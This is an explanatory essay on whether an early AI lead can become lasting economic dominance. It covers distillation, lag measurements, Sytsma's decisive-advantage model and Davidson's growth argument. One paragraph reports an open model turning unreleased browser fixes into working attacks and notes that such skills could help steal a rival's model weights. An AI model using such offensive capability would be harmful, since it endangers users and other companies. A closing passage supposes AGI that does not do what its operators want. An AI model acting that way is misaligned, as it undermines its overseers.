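Two releases in 2026 show that companies can withhold capability. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely but, as Axios reported in September, limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Both companies cited safety, because these models are unusually good at attacking computer systems, and neither case is evidence of an attempt to hold back rivals. Even so, a follower can't use or distil a model it can't access. The Mythos restriction kept the whole model from most rivals, but followers could still use Astra for most AI research,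 so the limit on its cyber capabilities would hardly have hindered the follower in Whitfill's example.

### Would automation stop the leaks?

Slater could take Arkwright's methods to America because he had worked with the machines. If AI takes over the research, perhaps only a few people, or none, will understand the newest methods. Rivals would then have hardly anyone to hire or bribe, and a company can probably prevent leaks from its AI systems more easily than leaks from thousands of employees.

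Imitation may also become too slow for followers to catch up. Suppose a follower needs nine months to understand a new product and build its own version. At the old pace of progress, the copy is nine months behind when it is ready. If AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast, the copy is behind by what used to be ninety months of progress.

But the follower has AI too, and it starts with clues that the inventor lacked, including the product itself, so it isn't obvious why AI would speed up invention more than imitation. If the follower's AI also made copying ten times as fast, the copy would again be only nine months out of date, measured at the old pace. With a weaker AI that made copying five times as fast, it would be eighteen months out of date. Whether followers can keep up therefore depends largely on how good an AI they can use. A leader that sells its best model speeds up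 imitation about as much as its own research, while one that withholds it during very rapid progress could leave imitators far behind.

Open models can already do some reverse engineering. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but that had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Working out how a rival trained its AI is much harder, but a thief could use the same skills to break into the rival's network. Automating AI research also makes theft more valuable, because a thief who copies the weights gets the AI that does the research as well as its results.

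Theft could become easier or harder, because the leader can use its better AI for defence. Pruet and colleagues point out that countries could use AI to uncover each other's secrets and to help create new ones that are very hard to detect, because the research would take place inside a small data centre.

### How far behind are the followers?

Most published measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. In simulated attacks on company networks, where a model has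 to plan and carry out many steps alone, it matched one from almost seven months earlier.

| Followers and test | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open models on the general index, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months on average |
| Open models on the general index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Chinese models on the general index, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
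| Open models from January to September 2025 on cyber tasks (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Open models from 2026 on cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 on a cyber index, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

All these figures measure the time since the leaders first reached the followers' current level. The calendar lead is the time the followers will need to reach the leaders' current level, and scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, warns against confusing the two. Suppose the gap is 8 points, the leader has been gaining 2 points a month, and the follower gains 1. The leader was at the follower's level four months ago, but the follower needs eight months to reach the leader's current level.

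A follower that is only a few months behind can also be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. That is compatible with a lag of four to seven months because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in between, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match those jumps equally quickly.

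Released models also don't fully show how far ahead the leader is, since companies use new models internally before releasing them. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers tune their models to well-known tests. Private tests may overstate it if testers run open models through outside providers that don't run them well.

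How close the Chinese model Kimi K3 comes to the leading American models depends on the test. In May, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But when the British and American institutes jointly tested it on developing attacks, it did much worse than the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation. This is plausible, because a model trained on another model's answers learns little about subjects the other model refuses to discuss.

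The lag has also varied widely over time. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. DeepSeek-R1 arrived only four months after the first version of o1, but didn't fully catch up with it. Followers have become more useful since then. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

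Old capabilities also become cheap quickly. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, training a model to a fixed level takes a ninth of the compute after two years. Prices for using models can fall even faster. AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28 on tasks that both models solved every time. These are list prices, so part of the difference may be profit margin. V4-Pro also did worse on the longer attacks. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models from a year or less before.

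### Why compute can preserve a lead

More efficient training helps the leader as well as followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of better algorithms. The access effect lets a follower reach an old capability with less compute, and the performance effect lets a leader get a better model from the compute it already has. By the time the follower has enough compute to reach a capability, the leader has usually built a better model.

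If a follower knows the same methods as the leader, a tenfold gap in compute between them remains tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) together, according to Epoch AI. Poorer companies may work harder to save compute, but richer ones can test more ideas, and some new methods give bigger gains in larger training runs. A follower that learned the leader's methods on the day of release would still have to train its own model, which might take three months.

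A rough calculation shows how a follower with much less compute can be only months behind. Suppose it trains with a tenth of the leader's compute, and both companies triple their algorithmic efficiency and make their training runs 4.5 times larger every year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level in a little under eleven months. If distillation cuts the compute it needs by two-thirds, it takes five and a half months. That is close to the measured lags, although other assumptions could give the same result. The follower never catches up, because the leader keeps improving. If progress speeds up equally for both, the follower's delay gets shorter, but the leader still has ten times the compute.

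Followers can eventually overcome a shortage of compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 per cent, partly because of American export controls. But the American chips were spread over many companies. OpenAI had only 5 to 10 per cent of the world total, so China could come close to the leading American company by putting most of its chips into one project. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, smuggle them in or, eventually, make enough of their own.

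Automated research could make compute matter more. In the AI Futures Project's model, a research workforce 1,000 times larger, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers, makes progress only 25 times faster because there isn't enough compute to test all its ideas. A country with two or four times as many talented people would gain little by comparison. A leader with more chips can also run more copies of its best AI on research, and Epoch AI thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. In April, Epoch AI described such gains as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. They may now be larger, since METR later found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed.

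### How sharing changes the feedback

When companies learn from one another, an improvement at one can speed up research at the others and then come back as further improvements. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

*R* = *χ* × *a* / *σ*

Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, *χ* is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and fades if *R* is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues' total elasticity has a closely related threshold.

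With several laboratories, each has its own number for how much of an improvement it carries into its next cycle, and further numbers for how much it gains from the others. In a simplified case with two laboratories, each carries 80 per cent of an improvement into its own next cycle and adds 30 per cent to the other's. An improvement worth 100 at the first laboratory becomes 80 there and 30 at the second, or 110 in total. A cycle later, the two have 73 and 48, or 121 in total. Without the exchange, the original 100 would have shrunk to 80 and then 64. The two laboratories therefore have a self-sustaining loop together, although neither has one alone.

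Burtsev also simulates three larger arrangements. In the first, closed laboratories share little and develop new models quickly, and the leader's own number is 1. In the second, three laboratories share much more, but each has a number below 1 and they put in 20 per cent less effort. In the third, rival blocs put in 20 per cent more effort than the closed laboratories, but ideas pass between them slowly and unevenly. The table gives the time until the first actor reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Burtsev sets halfway to a fixed ceiling on capability, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he sets four-fifths of the way there.

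| Arrangement | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open sharing | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs | 9.0 | 4.5 |

Burtsev chose the strategic numbers to illustrate the mechanisms, so the years are not forecasts, and other choices could change the order. In these simulations, secrecy lets the leading laboratory pull away gradually, but the leader also misses improvements others would have made to its ideas. With open sharing, the first laboratory reaches both levels sooner than the closed leader.

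## When does an early lead become lasting economic dominance?

Two countries can have nearly the same technology and very different incomes, because income also depends on how much they use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) traces the spread of 25 major inventions across 139 countries over two centuries. The delay before an invention arrived shrank faster in poor countries than in rich ones, but poor countries fell further behind in how intensively they used each invention. In 1820, average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. Comin and Mestieri estimate that differences in how technologies spread account for about three-quarters of that increase.

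The same could happen with AI. A follower that builds good models within months of the leader may still have too few chips to run them, or too few firms that use them. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models how an early lead could grow through computing capacity and adoption by firms, as well as through AI research.

Sytsma uses the term *decisive economic advantage* (DEA) for an early AI lead that compounds through the economy. The ratio of the leader's income to the follower's keeps rising, and the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter. A bloc with five times its rival's income has no DEA if the ratio is falling, while a bloc only 10 per cent ahead may have one if the ratio will keep rising. The follower may also be getting richer, as long as the leader gets richer faster.

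A DEA is also weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to dominate the world. Sytsma leaves open whether a leader with a DEA could turn its wealth into military or political power.

### The gaps in technology, deployment and hardware

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. Each makes a single product using capital, human labour and AGI, which here means AI that can do any work a person can. The income gap between them is:

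Δ*y* = *α* Δ*κ* + (1 − *α*)(Δ*x* + Δ*z*)

Each Δ is the natural logarithm of the leader's value minus the natural logarithm of the follower's. A Δ of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

- Δ*y* is the gap in income per person.
- Δ*κ* is the gap in capital per person, such as buildings and machines.
- Δ*x* is the gap in technology quality, meaning how much each unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI does the work.
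- Δ*z* is the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI labour each economy uses on top of its human labour.
- *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, which Sytsma sets at 0.3.

If the leader's technology is twice as good and the two blocs are otherwise equal, the gap in log income is 0.7 × ln 2, or about 0.49, which makes the leader's income 1.6 times the follower's. Better technology also makes investment more profitable, so the leader builds more capital. Once capital has fully adjusted, the leader's income is twice the follower's.

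Three more equations describe how the gaps change each year. Δ*h* is the gap in hardware, the physical capacity to run AI:

change in Δ*x* = *φ* + *λx* Δ*x* + *β* × (the smaller of Δ*z* and Δ*h*)

change in Δ*z* = *ξ* + *ρ* Δ*x* + *λz* Δ*z* − *τ* × (the amount by which Δ*z* exceeds Δ*h*, if any)

change in Δ*h* = *ψ* + *μ* Δ*y* + *λh* Δ*h*

| Term | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
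| *φ*, *ξ*, *ψ* | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| *λx* | How the technology gap affects its own growth: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying can offset | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *λz* | How fast the deployment gap closes as the follower adopts AI and the leader runs out of new uses | −0.36 to −0.09 |
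| *λh* | How fast the hardware gap closes as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| *β* | Learning by doing: how much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
| *μ* | How much a lead in income speeds up hardware building | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| *τ* | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A *λx* of −0.14 would halve the technology gap about every five years if nothing else affected it. A total elasticity above 1 in AI research pushes *λx* up, while copying pulls it down. The learning term uses the smaller of Δ*z* and Δ*h* because a company learns only from AI it runs, and a bloc can't run more than its hardware allows.

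Sytsma then distinguishes four cases, according to whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly and whether there is enough hardware:

| | Enough hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | Technology and deployment alone decide whether the gaps grow. Investment follows at once, so Δ*y* = Δ*x* + Δ*z*. | Hardware limits deployment. The gaps grow if the leader's income pays for new hardware fast enough. |
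| Slow capital | Technology and deployment still decide, but part of the income gap appears years later. | Both limits slow the leader down, but income, hardware and learning can still reinforce one another. |

A bloc can move between these cases as it builds or runs out of hardware. When capital adjusts slowly, the gap in capital moves 7 to 12 per cent of the remaining distance towards the gap in income each year. At 10 per cent, and with technology and deployment held fixed, covering half the distance takes about ten years. That gives a follower time to catch up before the leader's investments have fully paid off. But slow investment can't by itself stop the technology and deployment gaps from growing.

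### How the same lead can shrink or grow

In the simplest case, capital adjusts quickly and hardware is sufficient, so only the gaps in technology and deployment matter. Suppose the leader is about 22 per cent ahead in each, a log gap of 0.2. Its income is then about one and a half times the follower's. Suppose also that the temporary head start is over and that each gap on its own would close at 20 per cent a year, so *λx* and *λz* are both −0.2.

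With weak feedback, *β* and *ρ* are 0.1. Copying reduces the technology gap by 0.04 in the first year, but the leader's wider use of AI adds only 0.02. The gap shrinks, and the deployment gap shrinks with it for the same reason. With strong feedback, *β* and *ρ* are 0.3, so wider use adds 0.06 and both gaps grow. The leader's income relative to the follower's then develops like this:

| | Weak feedback | Strong feedback |
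|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.49 times | 1.49 times |
| Year 5 | 1.27 times | 1.93 times |
| Year 10 | 1.16 times | 2.97 times |
| Year 20 | 1.06 times | 19.2 times |

Sytsma gives two conditions for the gaps to shrink in this case. The sum *λx* + *λz* must be negative, and the product *λx* × *λz* must be larger than *β* × *ρ*. The sum is −0.4 in both versions of the example. The product is 0.04, which is larger than *β* × *ρ* under weak feedback (0.01) but smaller than it under strong feedback (0.09). Neither condition depends on the size of the initial lead. That size affects how soon the gap becomes large, but a lead of 1 per cent would also grow under strong feedback, and a lead of 1,000 per cent would eventually disappear under weak feedback.

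A bloc with weaker AI can still pull away if it deploys AI more widely. Suppose one bloc still leads in technology by 0.2, but the other is ahead in deployment by 0.3, or 35 per cent. Under strong feedback, the second bloc learns more because it uses AI more. It takes the technology lead in less than three years, and both gaps then grow in its favour. Sytsma's online summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, suggests that China could gain an advantage through large-scale deployment and construction, without having the best models. However, the United States and its allies start with more hardware. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which urges them to protect their position, calls their compute lead substantial.

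### Three routes to a growing gap

The most familiar route is an intelligence explosion, which here means any positive value of *λx*, however small. When *λx* is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's research by enough to outweigh everything the follower learns from the leader. At a *λx* of 0.1, the technology gap grows by 10 per cent a year even if wider use teaches the leader nothing. A positive *λx* is enough on its own to make the gaps diverge in all four cases.

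In the deployment flywheel, a bloc whose hospitals, factories and law firms use AI every day collects data on where the AI fails. Its developers fix the faults, the AI becomes good enough for more firms to use, and those firms supply more data. The bloc's leads in AI capability and deployment grow, even while followers keep copying the technology, if this feedback (*β* × *ρ*) is stronger than the followers' catch-up (*λx* × *λz*), as in the strong-feedback example.

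The third route, the hardware moat, matters when hardware is scarce. The leader spends part of its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it run more AI, learn more from it and earn still more. The follower has the same shortage but less money to overcome it. With fast capital, the gaps grow if:

*β* × *μ* > *λx* × (*λh* + *μ*)

The term *ρ* drops out because better technology can't increase deployment without hardware to run it on. The income that buys hardware replaces *ρ*.

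Sytsma illustrates the flywheel with a scenario in which all three gaps would close at 20 per cent a year on their own, but *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9 and *μ* is 0.1. With enough hardware, the logarithmic gaps would eventually grow by 70 per cent a year. With too little, the gaps would still grow, but only by about 15 per cent a year, because the hardware condition still holds (0.09 is larger than 0.02). A shortage of hardware therefore slows the leader a lot without necessarily letting the follower catch up.

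A successful flywheel soon needs more hardware than it has, so it tends to turn into a hardware moat.

### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these quantities for AGI, which doesn't yet exist in the model's sense, so Sytsma drew 4,000 sets of values at random from the ranges in the table and simulated 20 years for each. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. At its strongest, a 24-month head start could give the leader technology seven times as good as its rivals'.

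Sytsma calls a run a DEA-100 if the leader's income reaches a hundred times the follower's, and the main measure is how often this happens. Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to open a gap that large in 20 years. By comparison, the income gap between Western and other countries grew less than fourfold in 180 years. With a hundredfold gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire yearly income.

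| Length of head start | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, fast capital | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8 per cent | 38.8 per cent |
| 6 months | 52.8 per cent | 44.8 per cent |
| 12 months | 56.6 per cent | 45.6 per cent |
| 24 months | 62.0 per cent | 58.4 per cent |

In roughly 20 to 24 per cent of the runs, the blocs were converging. That share hardly changed with the length of the head start, as expected from the two conditions for a shrinking gap. In the remaining runs, the gap was growing but hadn't reached a hundredfold after 20 years. A follower at that point would hardly know it was losing, because the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher. Sytsma also counts these runs as DEAs because the gap would keep growing.

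Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive *λx*. The other 82 reached it through accumulation alone, 80 by the hardware moat and 2 by the flywheel. According to the online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 14.5 years without an intelligence explosion and about 10 years with one, although some runs with one took only three years.

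The flywheel is rare because few runs have enough hardware to sustain it until the gap is a hundredfold. Its own condition is easy to meet. If *λx* is −0.15 and *λz* is in the middle of its range, about 85 per cent of the possible pairs of *β* and *ρ* are strong enough to meet it.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

The simulations' shares of 40 to 60 per cent depend on which values Sytsma allowed, above all on the range for *λx*. That range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so about 62.5 per cent of the draws are positive. The gaps diverge in every run with a positive value. Most of the apparent evidence for divergence therefore comes from the choice of range, and the shares are not estimates of the chance that an AI lead becomes decisive.

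About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive *λx*, and 1,942 of those (roughly 78 per cent) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. If the range had ended at 0.1 instead of 0.5, a quarter of the draws would have been positive, and fewer than a quarter of all runs would have reached a hundredfold gap.

Sytsma takes the upper limit from research on how much automation could speed up software progress. If software progress becomes four times as fast, half of it matters for technology quality, and a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, the technology gap widens by about 0.5 a year. This is a fixed yearly amount, but the equation multiplies *λx* by the existing gap. The two match only when the gap is 1, or a ratio of 2.7. At a gap of 3, the gap widens by 1.5 a year under the equation, three times the estimate.

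The report's robustness checks don't settle this, because neither changes how often better AI is assumed to widen its own lead. Counting fiftyfold gaps instead of hundredfold ones adds about one percentage point, and changing capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 has a smaller effect.

The simulations are more useful for showing how the routes differ. Dominance can arise without an intelligence explosion, and having the best AI isn't enough to secure it if the lead keeps eroding. Predicting what would happen in practice requires measuring *λx*, *β* and *μ*.

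### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader's income had reached five times its own. In the strategy called full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to what it needs to build data centres. This weakens learning, slows the leader's research and makes it harder to turn income into hardware. In ecosystem containment, the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for instance through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

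| Response at a fivefold gap | Accumulation runs kept below a hundredfold gap | Intelligence-explosion runs kept below a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 30.1 per cent | 3.0 per cent |
| Medium denial | 67.5 per cent | 6.2 per cent |
| Strong denial | 92.8 per cent | 11.5 per cent |
| Strong containment | 19.3 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

Strong denial multiplies *β* and *μ* by 0.7 and lowers *λx* by 0.06 and *λh* by 0.03. In the flywheel scenario with too little hardware, these changes cut the growth of the gaps from about 15 per cent a year to less than 1 per cent, because the loop depends on learning and on buying hardware, and denial weakens both. A gap that would have grown from fivefold to a hundredfold in about seven years would instead barely grow in that time.

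If *λx* in the same scenario is 0.25, the middle of the positive range, strong denial lowers it to 0.19, so better AI still widens its own lead. The gaps grow by 29 per cent a year instead of 42 per cent, and the hundredfold gap arrives about a year later. In the runs of Sytsma's simulations that still reached a hundredfold gap, strong denial delayed it by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one.

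Much of this contrast follows from the assumption that even strong denial lowers *λx* by only 0.06, so most positive values in a range that extends to 0.5 stay positive. Experiments need compute, so cutting off chips might slow the leader's research much more than that. If it did, denial could work against an intelligence explosion too. The figures for accumulation also rest on only about 80 runs, and a gap that stays below a hundredfold for 20 years may still be growing.

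Earlier action generally works better because the gap is smaller. Strong denial prevents about a quarter of the intelligence-explosion cases if it begins at the earliest point tested, twice as many as when it begins at a fivefold gap. Against accumulation, strong denial works almost equally well at several early starting points, so a follower that can act forcefully has more time. It would still have to find out which route the leader was taking.

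The tests also provide little evidence on whether a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such measures. In the model, the measures have no cost and the leader doesn't retaliate. A follower that could prevent 93 per cent of the accumulation cases could also restore the balance, so by Sytsma's own definition most of those cases wouldn't be DEAs.

### If people remain a bottleneck

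The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so a bloc can keep raising its output by adding AI workers and capital, even if its human workforce doesn't grow. But human work could remain a bottleneck in the wider economy, as it could in AI research.

Sytsma derives a version with imperfect substitution and concludes that a DEA remains possible. The effect depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily AI can take the place of people. When it is above 1, output can keep growing with more AI even if the number of people stays fixed. When it is below 1, human work sets an upper limit. Sytsma's formula gives the following increases in effective labour when a bloc adds 1 per cent more AI labour:

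| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 per cent | 0.50 per cent |
| 9 times | 0.75 per cent | 0.10 per cent |
| 99 times | 0.91 per cent | 0.01 per cent |

Sytsma's claim that the drag from human work disappears as AI deployment grows is true only when the elasticity is above 1. Below 1, the drag gets worse, and a leader with eleven times as much AI labour as the follower could be hardly any richer as a result.

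Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that the tasks in an economy have an elasticity of substitution well below 1, and call the slowest tasks "weak links". They project that American growth will reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, they project that growth will explode around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. These numbers are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks were automated in the past, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

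In their model, a machine can fully replace a person in any single task, and the bottleneck comes from the tasks that machines can't yet do. Sytsma's analysis begins after AI has learned all of them. Weak links may therefore delay the contest without changing its outcome. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects the large gains to come only once AI can do the vast majority of these tasks.

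The wait could be shorter if AI learns new tasks from the data its use generates. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which AI learns fast enough to overcome the bottleneck, so machines eventually do every task even though the tasks depend on one another. The same data would drive the deployment flywheel, so a bloc that used AI more widely would also eliminate its weak links sooner.

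### Constant feedback and closed borders

The simulations keep every feedback at the same strength for 20 years, which leads to extreme income gaps. Each time the logarithmic gap doubles, the ratio between the two incomes is squared, so a fivefold gap becomes 25-fold and then 625-fold. Going from fivefold to 625-fold takes about nine years in the flywheel scenario with too little hardware. By the time the gap reached a hundredfold, the leader's income would be doubling every year relative to the follower's. Land, energy and the speed of construction would probably slow the leader well before then. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size.

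The research feedback is especially unlikely to stay constant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that AI progress keeps accelerating only if AI becomes both cheaper to run and able to do more of the research. If the share of research that only people can do shrinks too slowly, people become the bottleneck and growth slows. *λx* could then be positive for a few years and negative afterwards.

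Suppose the leader's technology starts out 1.65 times as good as the follower's. If *λx* is 0.4 for three years, it becomes 5.3 times as good. If *λx* then falls to −0.15, it is about 1.4 times as good ten years later, ignoring what the leader learns from deployment. A short intelligence explosion would therefore produce lasting dominance only if the leader used those years to build something the follower couldn't copy as easily, such as a large stock of hardware.

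The model also leaves out trade in AI. A follower could rent the leader's AI and raise its own output without closing the technology gap, although the leader would earn revenue from this. Several followers could pool their chips, and third countries could choose which bloc to supply. Companies inside each bloc also compete, so a country's hardware may be split among several projects.

Another simulation gives nearly the opposite result for autonomous AI. In *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), the United States keeps a stable lead over China while AI assists human workers. Once AI works independently, China gains ground because growth then depends on the number and capability of each country's AI agents, both of which rise quickly in China in the simulation. Whether making AI a full substitute for labour favours the leader or the follower therefore depends on which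 is assumed to expand faster.

Finally, Sytsma assumes that AGI does what its operators want. If it doesn't, the term *β* may have the wrong sign, because wider deployment would spread faults through the economy instead of helping the leader correct them. The leader might then have to withdraw systems that much of its income depended on, while a follower that had deployed less would have less to withdraw.

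## Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Sytsma's model compares a leader with a single rival, but to dominate the world economy, the leader would have to outgrow all other countries combined. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the leading AI country, probably the United States or China, might do this and come to produce more than 99 per cent of world output. It could then have a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Davidson calls the essay speculative, and he does not address whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

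### Why accelerating growth favours the biggest economy

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow by the same percentage each year, their relative size stays the same. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and if both grow at 2 per cent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects AGI to make growth *superexponential*, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Today an economy can use its output to build more machines, but it can't build more workers, and extra machines are of little use without people to run them. If AI and robots could do all mental and physical work, an economy could build its own labour, and the extra output would pay for still more labour. That alone might make growth fast but steady. But a bigger economy can also afford more research,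 so the robots would keep getting better and growth would speed up.

He illustrates this with an equation for a country that neither trades nor copies:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* *Y*₀ *t*)

*Y*₀ is the country's starting output, *t* is time, and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. At every moment the growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With starting outputs of 2 and 1 and a *k* of 0.1, two countries develop like this:

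| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |

At time 5 the larger economy's output would be infinite, so the equation can only describe growth up to some earlier point. The smaller economy follows the same path five periods later. As in AI research, a constant delay produces a widening gap when growth accelerates.

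Davidson also gives an example with more familiar numbers. If one country's output is 50 per cent larger than another's and both grow at 3 per cent a year, the follower is about 14 years behind. If growth later accelerates until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lag amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's output is 128 times the follower's.

### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

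The first objection is that countries trade. If several countries exchange goods and ideas freely, the size of the whole group determines how fast each of them grows. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading and the other countries formed a single bloc, the bloc would start three times as large as the United States. The American share falls from 25 per cent to less than 5 per cent by time 3 in Davidson's equation with starting outputs of 1 and 3.

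A leader needs more than half of world output, alone or with its allies, to outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it. With that share, it might still trade, because trade makes both sides richer, but it could refuse any deal that threatened its growing share. A country with only a quarter of world output can't bargain this way because it would fall behind if the talks failed.

Davidson thinks leading in AI could lift the United States above half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 73 per cent. By the same calculation, China would go from about 20 per cent to two-thirds. Britain's rise is a weak precedent, because it took four centuries and much of it came before the Industrial Revolution.

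A bloc could meet the condition sooner. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent of world output. But the bloc would fall below half if Australia left, and such a narrow majority takes a very long time to matter. The equation gives the growth a bloc would need before it produced 99 per cent of world output:

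| Bloc's starting share | Growth needed in its own output |
|---|---|
| 50.5 per cent | About 4,900-fold |
| 60 per cent | About 200-fold |
| 73 per cent | About 60-fold |

Growth could easily reach a physical limit before a bloc's output had risen 4,900-fold, so in practice the leader probably needs to start well above half.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

The equation treats output as a single quantity, but growth needs thousands of different products, and no country makes all of them. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could expand its chip production.

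Davidson replies that a country might accept this cost. Suppose the United States produces more than half of world output, and every country's output falls to a third of its previous level when trade suddenly ends. The American share stays the same, so the United States can still outgrow the others. If its economy doubles every year, it makes up the loss in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get a deal that preserves its lead.

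This answer assumes that the break hurts both sides equally. If the United States began with 60 per cent of world output and lost two-thirds of it, while the rest of the world lost only half, the two sides would then produce the same amount. The suppliers that are hardest to replace could therefore decide the outcome.

### Why the leader would have to stop its technology from spreading

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technology that others had already developed. Followers could copy AI and the products it designs in the same way.

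The leader's own companies would spread much of this technology by selling it. When an American firm sells a new robot abroad, engineers in the buyer's country can take it apart and learn from it. The sale makes the United States richer today but lowers its share of future output. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to ban many profitable sales or charge buyers for everything their country would learn from the product.

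Factories and workers outside the United States make diffusion more likely. AGI might give American companies plenty of mental labour, but they would still need machines, raw materials and, at first, manual workers, and most of these are in other countries. Davidson describes American AI instructing workers in a German factory on how to build better robots, which could then build the next generation in Germany. A single American company selling the AI could keep most of the profit, but if several competed, more of it would go to the German firm. A ban on selling AI abroad would cost American companies a lot of revenue and might send their customers to Chinese ones.

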